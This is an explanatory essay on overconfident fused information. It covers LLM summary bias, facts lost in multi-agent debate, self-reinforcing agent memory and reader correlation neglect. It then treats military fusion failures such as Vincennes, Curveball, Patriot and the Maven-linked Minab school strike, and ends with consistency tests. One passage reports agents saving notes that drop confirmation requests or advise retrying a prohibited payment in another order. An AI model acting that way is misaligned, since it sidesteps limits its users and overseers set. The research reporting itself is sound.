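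A summary can also make a claim broader without making it sound less certain. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They checked whether the summaries changed a specific group to a whole category, past tense to present, or a finding to a recommendation. The change of tense is a particular risk in flood reports, because "was impassable at six" and "is impassable" can lead to different decisions the next morning.

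Twenty of 100 medical abstracts contained such broad claims. When ChatGPT-4o summarized the abstracts, 65 of its summaries contained them, and 80 did when the prompt told it to avoid inaccuracies. Summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee also tested GPT models and DeepSeek on full medical articles. The odds of a broad claim were almost five times as high in those models' summaries as in summaries by human experts. Peters and Chin-Yee counted every broadened claim without judging whether the evidence might have justified it, and the models date from early 2025 or before.

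Specific instructions work better than a general call for accuracy. Belem and colleagues told their models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty. In news rewriting, this lowered the share of sentences whose certainty changed from 64% to 42%, and increases became about as common as decreases. This removes most of the bias on average, but a manager reading about one bridge still has a good chance of seeing a claim stated with more or less certainty than in the source. The two studies also found different effects of temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Setting it to zero made broad claims much rarer in one study, but made models raise certainty more often in the other.

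### Facts that drop out of a discussion

Some systems have several language models discuss the evidence before reporting a conclusion. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracked which facts such a discussion loses. The researchers split the background of 1,044 news issues and 710 moral dilemmas into short, separate facts, and marked a fact as critical if omitting it could change the verdict. Each agent (a language model with its own instructions) received some of the facts and a starting position, yes or no. The agents exchanged answers for three rounds, and after each round the researchers checked which facts still appeared in any agent's answer.

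By the end, 22% to 72% of the critical facts no longer appeared in any answer. GPT-4.1 lost more than half in every set-up, while Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 lost between 22% and 38%. Repeated rewriting explains only part of the loss. On the news issues, GPT-4.1 agents lost 19% of the critical facts when they wrote three rounds of answers without seeing each other's work, compared with 68% when every agent read all the others' answers.

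The facts that survived were more general than the ones that disappeared. In a discussion of the flood, "a bridge is closed" would probably outlast "the caller had walked up from the south and saw no sign", although the second would let someone work out which bridge the caller meant. GPT-5 judged that the surviving facts supported a misleading account in 58% of the news issues and 65% of the dilemmas. For the facts that all the agents still shared, the figure was about 90% or higher.

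Wan and colleagues also tested discussion on dilemmas that a single model had judged correctly with the full background, and 19% of the resulting judgments were wrong. Some of those errors might have occurred without any discussion, because a model that judged a dilemma correctly once could get it wrong on a second attempt.

The agents agreed more as facts were lost, so their agreement is weak evidence that they considered everything. Telling agents to be stubborn kept them disagreeing but saved hardly any more of the facts. Mixing models from three developers helped more. On the news issues, the mixed models kept 60% of the critical facts, while three versions of GPT kept 36%.

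### A conclusion that comes back as evidence

The case in the last row of the table can occur only when a system's output returns to it as input, and agents that keep notes are built to reuse their output this way. If an agent concludes on Monday that the bridge is closed and saves that conclusion, on Tuesday it may retrieve the note alongside reports from people who were at the bridge.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied this loop using an agent that answers questions from a store of records, writes each answer back as a new record, and never deletes anything. In 220 runs that began with 90% of the records false, all but 3.6% ended with the store either almost free of false records or almost full of them.

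The tipping point is easiest to see when false records are rare. Let them make up a small share $f$ of the store, and let the agent retrieve $k$ records at a time. It then encounters a false one with a probability of about $kf$. If it copies the false answer with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise answers correctly, a share $kf\gamma$ of the new records will be false. The store gets worse if this is more than $f$, which means

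$$\gamma>\frac1k$$

An agent that retrieves five records therefore spreads an error if it copies a lone false record more than 20% of the time. This threshold, $1/k$ for $k$ retrieved records, correctly predicted the direction of drift in 353 of 360 runs with real facts. Stronger models were also affected. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended all 20 of its runs with an almost entirely false store.

Chen and colleagues made matters worse when, as a safeguard, they admitted only records that passed a consistency check. The false majority took over in every run, and the stores ended up 99.3% false. Labeling each record with its source helped only if the labels were related to whether the records were true. Adding verified facts did help, but when they were added mattered more than how many there were, because the first few steps largely determined how a run would end. The exact rates depend on how the agent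 searches its store. Most of these runs drew records at random, and ranking them by similarity instead changed the share of runs that ended badly by 50 percentage points.

Notes, like summaries, can lose their qualifications. *The Memory Trap* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to go ahead without checking, which the agent saves as a general rule not to ask for confirmation. Even when a note states the right limits, the agent may infer a wider rule when it reads the note. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an agent that tries a prohibited form of payment and blames the failure on the order of its steps. It then saves, as a lesson from experience, advice to retry the prohibited payment in a different order.

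### What readers do with repetition

Experiments suggest that many people would not notice that three relayed accounts in a briefing all come from the same report, at least when the overlap takes some effort to see.

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, had people estimate a number from four messages. In one group, the messages were four independent signals. In the other, the first message was a signal and each of the other three was the average of that signal and a new one. Averaging the second group's messages gives the first signal a weight of 62.5% instead of 25%. A fusion node similarly gives too much weight to a measurement when its neighbours have already mixed it into what they send.

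In one task from a later version, the group with independent signals saw 810, −822, −99 and 409, which average 74.5. Its median estimate was 75, almost exactly right. The second group saw 810, −6, 355.5 and 609.5, which average 442.25, and its median estimate was 208.5.

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann score each person from 0 (full correction for overlap between messages) to 1 (no correction). In the main experiment, the median was 0.68 with overlapping messages and 0.05 with independent ones. With triple the payment for accuracy, the median for overlapping messages was still 0.65, and people did not improve over ten tasks. A statistical model split them into about 17% who corrected almost fully and 83% who corrected little. But most of them could do the arithmetic once they saw that it was necessary. The median error disappeared in a simpler version of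 the experiment, and directing people's attention to the underlying signals had a large effect.

In *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019), the overlap was easier to see. People read four articles predicting that Japan's economy would improve and one predicting that it wouldn't. When each positive article cited a different expert, their confidence was 15 points higher on a 100-point scale than that of people who had read one article on each side. When all four cited the same expert, it was still 13 points higher. The readers generally remembered which experts the articles had cited, so they had noticed the repetition but hadn't discounted it.

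The bridge case is closer to another of their experiments, about whether a bear had been on a school campus. Four articles citing different witnesses raised confidence by 23 points, while four citing the same witness raised it by only 4. People seem to understand that repeating one person's sighting adds little. A manager could therefore discount the relays correctly if the briefing made clear that they all came from a single volunteer.

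The size of the effect is uncertain. In 2023, Boyce and colleagues reported that a student project had failed to replicate Yousif and colleagues' finding. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed people up to ten social media posts about genetically modified crops. The first few posts raised confidence about equally whether they cited one expert or several. After that, confidence kept rising only when the posts cited new experts. Readers may well count one source as two or three, but these results give little reason to think they would count it as ten.

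Much less is known about how far readers trust a summary because an AI system wrote it. Belem and colleagues cite research in which confident wording from language models changed people's beliefs more and led them to rely too much on the models. The experiments on repetition used articles, posts and numbers, not AI summaries, so how the two effects combine is unknown. But a briefing that correctly gives 0.38 can still mislead if it lists the police log, the news site and the rescue service as its sources, because the reader may count them again.

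### Working back from the briefing

A manager who doubts the 0.98 can correct it if the system has kept the input to each step. With identifiers, the manager could trace the three relays and the bulletin to one call. Dividing the odds of 64 by $4^3$ then gives odds of 1, a probability of 0.50. If the volunteer's original words were also kept, the software can replace the last factor of 4 with 2.45, which brings the probability back to 0.38. The participants who saw overlapping messages could have made a similar correction, because doubling −6 and subtracting 810 gives the hidden signal of −822.

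None of this is possible from the final figure alone, because four independent reports would also have produced 0.98. Similarly, once a hedge has been dropped, "the bridge is impassable" could have come from a witness who was sure or one who had doubts, and even a stronger language model can't determine which without the original text. Facts that drop out of a discussion can also be recovered from the agents' starting material, but only while it still exists and if someone thinks to consult it. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) reports that linking an agent's memories to their evidence reduces the harm those memories do.

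Errors that have already shaped later work are harder to remove. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that deleting a faulty rule from an agent's memory leaves behind the actions the agent took under that rule, and the agent can derive the same rule from them again. They had agents keep only the record of what happened, write new guidance for each task, and discard that guidance afterwards. In all four comparisons, these agents had a higher success rate than agents that stored their guidance, by 3 to 28 percentage points. The tasks were household chores in a text simulation and online shopping, so the size of the gain may not carry over to intelligence reports.

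An error does much less damage when other evidence supports the right answer. In *MemDoctor* (2026), researchers planted false values in an agent's memory. The agent's failure rate rose by 68 percentage points when nothing else supported the right answer, but by only 10 when other records or the original images did. After learning that an answer was wrong, the agent recovered the right one within five attempts in 62% of 247 failures, but managers rarely get that kind of feedback before acting.

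New observations can also outweigh an inflated conclusion, but it takes more of them. Suppose a photograph favours "passable" by 20 to 1. It would lower a correct probability of 0.38 to 0.03, but an inflated probability of 0.98 only to 0.76. The manager would need a second, independent photograph to get down to 0.14.

Some losses are permanent. If nobody wrote down where the volunteer was standing and the water has since fallen, visiting the bridge now won't show whether it was impassable that evening. And if the convoy has already lost five hours to the detour, correcting the map won't recover them.

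## Failures of fused pictures in war and intelligence

The flooded bridge is invented, but official inquiries have reconstructed several real errors in similar detail. The older cases involved people working with software that followed fixed rules. The latest involve the Maven Smart System, parts of which were trained on data.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed the plane was an F-14 fighter about to attack. A US Navy investigation led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's accounts with the ship's recorded data and found that the ship's radar had tracked the airliner correctly as it climbed along a civilian air route.

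The error began with an identification signal. Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radio challenge with a code, and the airliner was sending a civilian one. But an operator on the Vincennes also reported a military code, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator had aimed the challenge at the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The gate, the area from which the equipment accepted replies, stayed there while the airliner flew on. The military code therefore probably came from an aircraft at the airport and was wrongly matched to the airliner, an error known in tracking as misassociation.

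Crew members then reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the recordings show it was climbing. The investigators blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the crew unconsciously distorted data to fit the attack they expected. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the captain had less than four minutes to decide.

Kristen Dotterway's 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School offers another explanation for the reported descent. Two ships had given the airliner different track numbers. After the software merged the tracks, it reused the spare number for a distant US aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate data about the US aircraft instead of the airliner. If this explanation is right, the second error was also a misassociation, and stress explains less of it. Nobody has proved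 this explanation or established which aircraft sent the military code.

### Iraq's biological weapons, 2002 and 2003

In October 2002 US intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, and described mobile factories for making them. Inspectors found neither after the invasion. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that virtually all the information on the mobile factories came from one Iraqi engineer in Germany, codenamed Curveball, and that he had made it up.

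German intelligence questioned an Iraqi defector known as Curveball and passed what he said to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which turned it into almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. If a reader treated 100 reports as independent, and each had a likelihood ratio of only 1.05, together they would multiply the reader's odds that his claims were true by 131.

The analysts knew that these reports had one source, so the double counting mostly happened later. The commission found that the daily briefs for the president and other senior officials gave an impression of "many corroborating reports where in fact there were very few sources". Experiments find the same error, called correlation neglect, in ordinary readers.

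Counting Curveball only once would still have left his false eyewitness account and the other sources that seemed to confirm it. Secretary of State Colin Powell cited four sources, including Curveball, when he presented the case to the UN Security Council in February 2003. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled one of the other three a fabricator, but nobody had attached that warning to that source's report. Another later withdrew his account.

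Satellite images from 2001 contradicted Curveball's account by showing a wall across the route he said the trucks used, but analysts explained the wall as Iraqi deception. Officials still disagree about who knew of the doubts. Tyler Drumheller, a senior CIA officer, said he had warned the agency's leaders before Powell's speech, but its director and deputy director said they remembered no such warning. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had lied.

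### Patriot missiles, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defence batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged all nine engagements successful or probably successful. But Patriots also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the radar.

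The software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Both times the radar had detected a real object in roughly the right place, but the software mislabeled it. A working cross-check could have corrected the label, but the Tornado's transponder sent no valid reply and the battery's own long-distance communications equipment had not yet arrived. The British inquiry thought the transponder had most likely lost power but could not prove it.

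In its 2005 summary, the Defense Science Board blamed poor identification equipment, weak links between sensors, and a largely automatic operating mode that crews had learned to trust. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so even very rare errors were likely to occur. Suppose the software recognised 99% of missiles and mistook one sortie in 1,000 for a missile. It would flag the nine missiles, but also 41 friendly aircraft, so a "missile" label would be right only 18% of the time. The designers had expected heavy missile attacks, in which the same label would usually be right.

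### What the Maven Smart System combines

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme for finding objects in drone video. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) traces its growth into a tool that brings many data feeds together on one screen. Google was the first technology partner, and Palantir took over after Google left in 2018.

In Iran, Maven combined satellite and drone images with radar signals and electronic communications, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The system also identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and drafts attack plans. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it, according to Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026). So Maven contains both kinds of learned fusion: networks that interpret sensor data and aggregator models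 that read text.

The Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme in March 2026. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) credits it with supporting almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. By September it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to the military's AI chief, quoted in Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). Using fewer systems reduces copying by hand, but it may also give people fewer chances to notice when two systems disagree.

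Public figures on Maven's accuracy are old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly and human analysts 84%. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures measure object recognition by earlier models, not how well the current system combines its sources.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. It killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, according to the UN and Iranian officials cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), though other counts differ.

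The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Satellite images date the dividing wall to 2015, according to a *Washington Post* analysis carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The New York Times (2026) found from other images that, by the time of the strike, the watchtowers near the building were gone and the school had three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls.

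People briefed on the inquiry's preliminary findings told the *Times* that the Defense Intelligence Agency's target coding still labeled the building as military when it reached Central Command, the headquarters running the war. According to Just Security, officers there then reportedly created the strike coordinates without checking the data against current images.

Later reports added missed chances to catch the error:

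- An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system with no link to the main military database. This comes from US press reports relayed by 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese news brief.
- A separate surveillance tool detected the changes, but its findings never reached the database, as a source told CNN. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises that report.
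- The Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials bypassed them for "expediency".

The error resembles a misassociation in time, because a record that had once been correct was applied to a building whose use had since changed. A Kalman filter adds uncertainty whenever it predicts an object's position without a new measurement, but a database entry labeled "military" looks as certain after ten years as it did on the day an analyst wrote it. If 0.5% of such sites changed use each year, a list of 1,000 entries that nobody had checked for a decade would contain about 49 wrong ones.

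AI's role is less clear. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed people. They said the compound was a fixed target that had probably been on Central Command's list for years, whereas the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers would normally have checked the target again in the last day or two, and could have asked for software to compare old and new images. Albergotti could not establish whether anyone asked for that comparison.

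By September, however, US officials were telling the press that investigators had named excessive reliance on AI as well as flawed intelligence and outdated images. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information in the underlying intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for that data or for spotting gaps in it.

These accounts fit together if people created the wrong entry and others later assumed that software had checked it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI sped up the use of the faulty intelligence in a strike but did not necessarily produce it. CNN's account of bypassed alerts is harder to fit with the others. If the alerts were in Maven, staff were wrong to rely on warnings that their own command was ignoring. If they were in another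 system, Maven may have shown the target without the alerts.

Public evidence does not establish whether Maven recommended this target or whether a language model handled any document about it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Even if those reports are correct, the school could have come from the older list.

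The many news stories about Minab also rest on fewer independent sources than one might expect. The *Washington Post* confirmed the preliminary finding with two of its own sources, but they and the people who spoke to the *Times* had probably learned it from the same inquiry. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In mid-October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The report could still change the account of the software's role. The evidence for outdated data is much firmer, because anyone can compare the satellite images.

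### Early Maven in Somalia

An investigation of November 2026 by Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, and The Intercept looked at a much earlier version of Maven. The US military introduced Maven's image-recognition software at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. The investigation compared Airwars' records for the two years before and the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) sets out the results:

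| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The rise in the share of harmful strikes, from roughly 14% to a little over 20%, could easily be due to chance with so few strikes.

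Targeting rules changed at almost the same time. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be safe. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. A comparison that splits the data in December 2017 can't separate the effect of the looser rules from Maven's, because those rules were in force for about nine months of the "before" period and all of the "after" period. A country where the rules changed but Maven was absent would make a better comparison.

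Correcting for the number of strikes wouldn't settle the question, because Maven was partly meant to find more targets faster and may have caused some of the extra strikes. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and the article concedes that it is nearly impossible to draw significant conclusions about AI's role. Shabibi's version for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), says there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, but the same data can't rule out that harm would have been greater without it.

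The airstrike records combine news reports, military statements, human rights investigations and social media posts. *Back Again How Airborne Strikes Against al Shabaab Further U.S. Imperialism* (2023) took 329 likely US strikes from Airwars' data, of which the military's Africa Command had claimed only 245. If local reporting improved after 2017, the counts would have risen even if the actual number of strikes had not.

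Official figures are also an unreliable baseline. In 2019 Africa Command maintained that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* reported. Weeks later, after a year of denials recorded by Airwars (2018), it admitted that civilians had died in an April 2018 strike. By February 2020 the command had counted two civilian deaths, while Airwars had documented between 71 and 139 since 2007, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020).

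The 2026 article includes no reply from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson responded that Maven's technology is critical to deterring wars and protecting civilians in them, but didn't address the Somali figures. Palantir joined the project after the software had reached Somalia.

Maven's role is better documented in one strike in Syria. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the software detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat. He said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. The software correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection could not show who was in it, which is the point in dispute.

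### When a second source prevented an error

The best evidence for combining sources comes from false alarms that ended without harm. On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet missile attack entered the live computers of NORAD, the US and Canadian air defence command. Screens at NORAD, at the bomber and missile headquarters and at the Pentagon showed the attack. Fighters took off, but officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly and learned that none had detected a launch. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced false missile counts, and the same check showed that they were wrong. The US General Accounting Office described both incidents in a 1981 report on the warning system.

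One computer fed all the screens in 1979, so their agreement was no protection against its errors. Officers were protected because they could still reach the sensor data separately from the fused picture. In 1988 the captain of the frigate USS Sides was watching the same airliner as the Vincennes and separately concluded that it was no threat, but his view didn't reach the Vincennes in time.

Better fusion might also have prevented the strike in Minab. Suppose the target record had justified a 95% probability that the building was military (odds of 19 to 1), and that the analyst's 2019 note was 20 times as likely to be written about a school as about a military building. Combining the two would have lowered the probability to 49%, and any reviewer who saw that figure would have wanted a new photograph. Albergotti adds that an internet search or a scan of Iranian business listings would have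 turned up the school. But a program that always uses the official database's label when sources conflict would have kept the old label and hidden the disagreement.

Successful checks rarely lead to public inquiries, so the published cases make fusion look worse than it is. They don't show how often a single source or a combined picture is wrong.

### What the cases say about learned systems

The errors of 1988, 2002 and 2003 happened without neural networks. A learned system given only the same misplaced signal, repeated source or wrong label would also be misled. It might do better if it also received contrary evidence, such as the satellite image of the wall in Iraq or the evidence that the airliner was climbing, but these cases don't test that. The Minab reports describe an old record and people's misplaced trust in software, but don't identify any wrong output from a learned component.

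Researchers could test current models on the Minab case by giving them the old target record and images from before the strike. They could do the same for hundreds of other sites, including some whose use had changed and some whose use hadn't. Albergotti writes that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, but only a test that included unchanged sites could show how many false alarms the models would raise along with the correct ones.

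Learned systems may also be harder to investigate. Fogarty's team could compare each statement by the crew with recorded radar data. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the military ethicist Joseph Chapa warned that it is hard to reconstruct how a complex statistical system reached a recommendation, and that small changes in its input can greatly change its output. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) also quotes the governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn, who doubted that a person supervising several such systems could recognise a wrong recommendation in time. An inquiry would need the exact inputs, the model version and what the reviewer saw on the screen, none of which is public for Minab.

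## Tests for an overconfident picture

Testing a picture for overconfidence requires something to compare it with, such as the ship's recordings in the Vincennes inquiry. In a simulation or an instrumented trial, engineers can use the true position of every object. In daily use they don't know the true positions, so they can only compare the picture with new measurements or with other versions of itself.

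### When engineers know the truth

The standard measure is the normalised estimation error squared, or NEES. If $x$ is the true value, $\hat x$ the estimate and $P$ its stated covariance, then

$$\text{NEES}=(x-\hat x)^{\top}P^{-1}(x-\hat x)$$

For a single quantity, the normalized estimation error squared (NEES) is the squared error divided by the stated variance. An estimate that is 2 centimetres off has a NEES of 1 if its stated variance is 4 square centimetres, and 100 if it is 4 square millimetres. *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (Rønning, Saqib and Wąsowski, 2026) uses this example to show that ordinary error scores are the same in both cases.

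If the errors average zero and the covariance is right, NEES averages $n$, the number of estimated quantities. A higher average means the estimate is overconfident, and a lower one means it is too cautious. Individual values vary widely, following a chi-square distribution with $n$ degrees of freedom, so engineers average over many runs. *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) gives 95% limits of 1.68 and 4.7 for ten runs and three quantities. For a single run, the limits are 0.22 and 9.35. A tracker that states half its actual variance would exceed the upper limit in about 20% of single runs and about 80% of ten-run averages.

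To run the test in simulation, engineers repeat one scenario with fresh random noise and average NEES over the runs at each moment. A single average over the whole scenario could hide the fact that a tracker is too cautious on straight segments and overconfident in turns.

In a trial with real vehicles, the tracker is compared with a more accurate positioning system, which has errors of its own. If the reference system's error variance is half the tracker's and the two errors are independent, a perfectly consistent tracker will have an average score of 1.5 per quantity instead of 1. If both rely on the same satellite fix, their shared error cancels and the tracker looks better than it is. Successive moments in one recording also don't count as separate runs. Rønning and colleagues give an example of 1,000 scans in which each score has a correlation of 0.99 with the one before, which makes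 the correct margin of error for the average thirteen times as wide as it would be if the scans were independent.

NEES can average its expected value even when a tracker is overconfident in one direction. Suppose a tracker reports an error variance of 1 both east–west and north–south, but the actual variances are 1.8 and 0.2. NEES averages 2, the expected value for two quantities, although the tracker badly understates its east–west error. Checking each direction separately would reveal this.

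A coverage check counts how often the truth falls inside the stated interval. *A Question of Time* (2021) applied one to a filter that estimates the time delay between two sensors. An interval of three standard deviations should contain the truth in 997 of 1,000 trials. After ten seconds of simulated data, it did so in 189 trials on one trajectory and 3 on another. The filter had become so overconfident that it ignored new data, and running it for 100 seconds didn't help. Coverage is easier to explain to a commander than NEES, but it counts a near miss and an enormous error the same way.

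Rønning and colleagues tested four filters that estimate a ground vehicle's position from lidar and motion sensors, using 67 recorded tracks. The stated covariances were two to seven orders of magnitude too small. In the worst case, in an urban tunnel, the stated uncertainty was centimetres, but the estimated position was off by kilometres. The researchers traced the problem to filters treating each lidar measurement as if it carried more new information than it did. The stated covariance depended mostly on the software's settings, so it did not indicate when the position estimate was badly wrong.

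The test works equally well on covariances from a neural network. *CoCo-InEKF* (2026) used it on a robot whose network estimates how reliable each ground contact is. Across 100 dance movements, the filter was at least as consistent as an older design that received the true contacts, even though the new filter was not trained for consistency.

Any of the three mechanisms can raise NEES, as earlier examples show:

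- Misassociation: the nearest-neighbour track at 98 metres had a stated variance of 4 and a mean squared error of 23.2, which gives an average NEES of 5.8.
- Double counting: after three careless exchanges, the two nodes stated a variance of 0.125 instead of 0.5, which gives 4.
- Correlated errors: ten sensors with a correlation of 0.3 stated 0.10 instead of 0.37, which gives 3.7.

The result therefore shows that there is a problem, but not its cause. In a simulation, engineers can look for the cause by giving the tracker the correct matches, removing repeated data or making the sensor errors independent, one change at a time. The causes can interact, though. Drummond, Perrella and Waugh (2006) point out in *On target track covariance consistency* that a poor covariance itself causes wrong matches, so removing repeated data may also reduce their number.

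### When only new measurements are available

A tracker in use can compare each new measurement with its prediction. The normalised innovation squared (NIS) measures the difference, and is the same covariance-weighted distance $D$ that trackers use for gating. To check the tracker, engineers average the NIS over many measurements. The average should equal the number of quantities in each measurement. *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021) explains that a higher average points to an overconfident or biased estimator, and a lower one to an overcautious estimator.

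Noise in a new measurement can hide overconfidence from the NIS test. After ten careless exchanges, the two nodes have a stated variance of 0.001 and an actual variance of 0.5, so NEES averages about 500. If a new measurement has variance 1, the innovation's stated variance is 1.001 and its actual variance is 1.5, so NIS averages only 1.5. Even the average NIS over 50 separate cases would exceed its 95% limit only 57% of the time.

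Gating weakens the test further, because it removes the measurements that fit the prediction worst. The usual chi-square limits don't apply to the measurements that remain, according to *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025). For a single quantity and a 99% gate, NIS averages 0.92 instead of 1 when $S$, the stated covariance of the gap between prediction and measurement, is correct. If $S$ is only a quarter of what it should be, NIS averages 1.8 instead of the 4 it would average without the gate. The gate would also reject 20% of correct measurements instead of 1%, so engineers should watch the rejection rate as well. In heavy clutter, however, they can't easily tell rejected measurements of the target from false returns.

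Misassociation can even make NIS look better. A nearest-neighbour tracker picks the closest measurement, so a wrong match often gives a low value. In the example of three aircraft in a row, the misaligned sensor's tracks matched the wrong aircraft with a $D$ close to zero.

A shared offset can leave no trace at all. Suppose two sensors each have variance 1 and both read 3 too high because they use the same misaligned map. The offset cancels in the difference between the readings, which averages zero and has a variance of 2, exactly as the stated variances predict, so the normalised disagreement averages 1. But the fused estimate has a stated variance of 0.5 and an actual mean squared error of $3^2+0.5$, so its NEES averages

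$$\frac{9.5}{0.5}=19$$

instead of 1. The stated 95% interval contains the truth about 1% of the time. With ten such sensors the average rises to 91, and every pair still agrees normally. A tracker that uses only these sensors has the same problem, because its predictions contain the same offset as each new measurement.

A third sensor without the offset would expose the problem. If it also has variance 1, its normalised disagreement with the fused estimate averages $(9+1.5)/1.5 = 7$. That still doesn't show which side is wrong, and a 99% gate would discard 45% of the readings from the only correct sensor.

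Rønning and colleagues turn this comparison into a one-sided test for two estimators. If the estimates disagree by more than their covariances allow, at least one is overconfident, provided their errors aren't negatively correlated. Agreement doesn't show whether either is overconfident. Trackers use the same statistic to decide whether two tracks belong to the same object, so a large disagreement may also mean that the estimates describe two different aircraft.

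### Asking a language model again

A summary from a language model has no covariance to test. A simple substitute is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, compares the answers' meanings instead of their wording. As *HalluScan* (2026) describes it, software collects $K$ answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the semantic entropy is

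$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

If seven of ten answers say the bridge is impassable and three say it is open, the entropy $H$ is 0.61. If all ten agree, it is 0, and if all ten differ, it is 2.3. Generating the extra answers takes computing time, but *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) presents an estimator that needs 41% fewer answers on average for the same performance.

Comparing several answers generated from the same reports can reveal doubt about which object a report describes. If a report might refer to either of two bridges, some answers may name one and some the other. But duplicated reports and errors shared between reports affect every answer, so the comparison may not reveal them.

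The method also misses errors that a model repeats. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked four models factual questions and sampled 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong. When the mistakes varied, the chance that a wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one was between 0.82 and 0.92. When all the answers repeated the same mistake, the chance was between 0.36 and 0.54, and guessing would give 0.5.

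That failure follows partly from the definition, since the researchers selected errors that did not vary. It is more worrying that varying errors became rarer in larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, but repeated errors did not. Other methods also did worse on the repeated errors. A model's own rating of whether its answer was true scored between 0.53 and 0.75, and classifiers trained on the model's internal activations scored between 0.75 and 0.86.

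Estimates of how common such errors are depend on the model and the measure. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), about 12% of the false answers from a small Llama model were identical in all ten attempts. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that, on questions the models could answer correctly, 10% to 40% of false answers were above the paper's certainty threshold.

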